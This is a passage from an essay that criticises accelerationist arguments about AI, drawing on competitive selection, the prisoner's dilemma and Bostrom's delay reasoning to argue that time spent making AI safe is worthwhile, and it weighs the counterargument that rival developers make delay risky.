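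This is a much better argument, because it starts from something that people do value. But competition preserves whatever is good at competing, which may not be what the competitors originally cared about. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population that starts with 90% cooperators ends up with almost none, and every defector was keeping up with the competition. Jezos declares no particular allegiance to biological life in his notes, so by his standards a future without people could still count as a success. Someone who accepted the advice for the sake of their children would have reason to object to that.

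The advice also doesn't imply that we should go fast. Suppose a civilisation could last for a billion years. Spending ten extra years making AI safe would use one hundred-millionth of that time, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003 about delays in settling space. The same reasoning applies to someone who only wants to disperse as much energy as possible over the whole future, because an extinct civilisation disperses none.

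An accelerationist can reply that delay is also dangerous. A less careful rival might build advanced AI first, or a temporary pause might become permanent stagnation. These are serious concerns, and they could outweigh the benefits of caution. To find out, we would have to compare the risks of particular AI systems and policies, which we can't do using thermodynamics.
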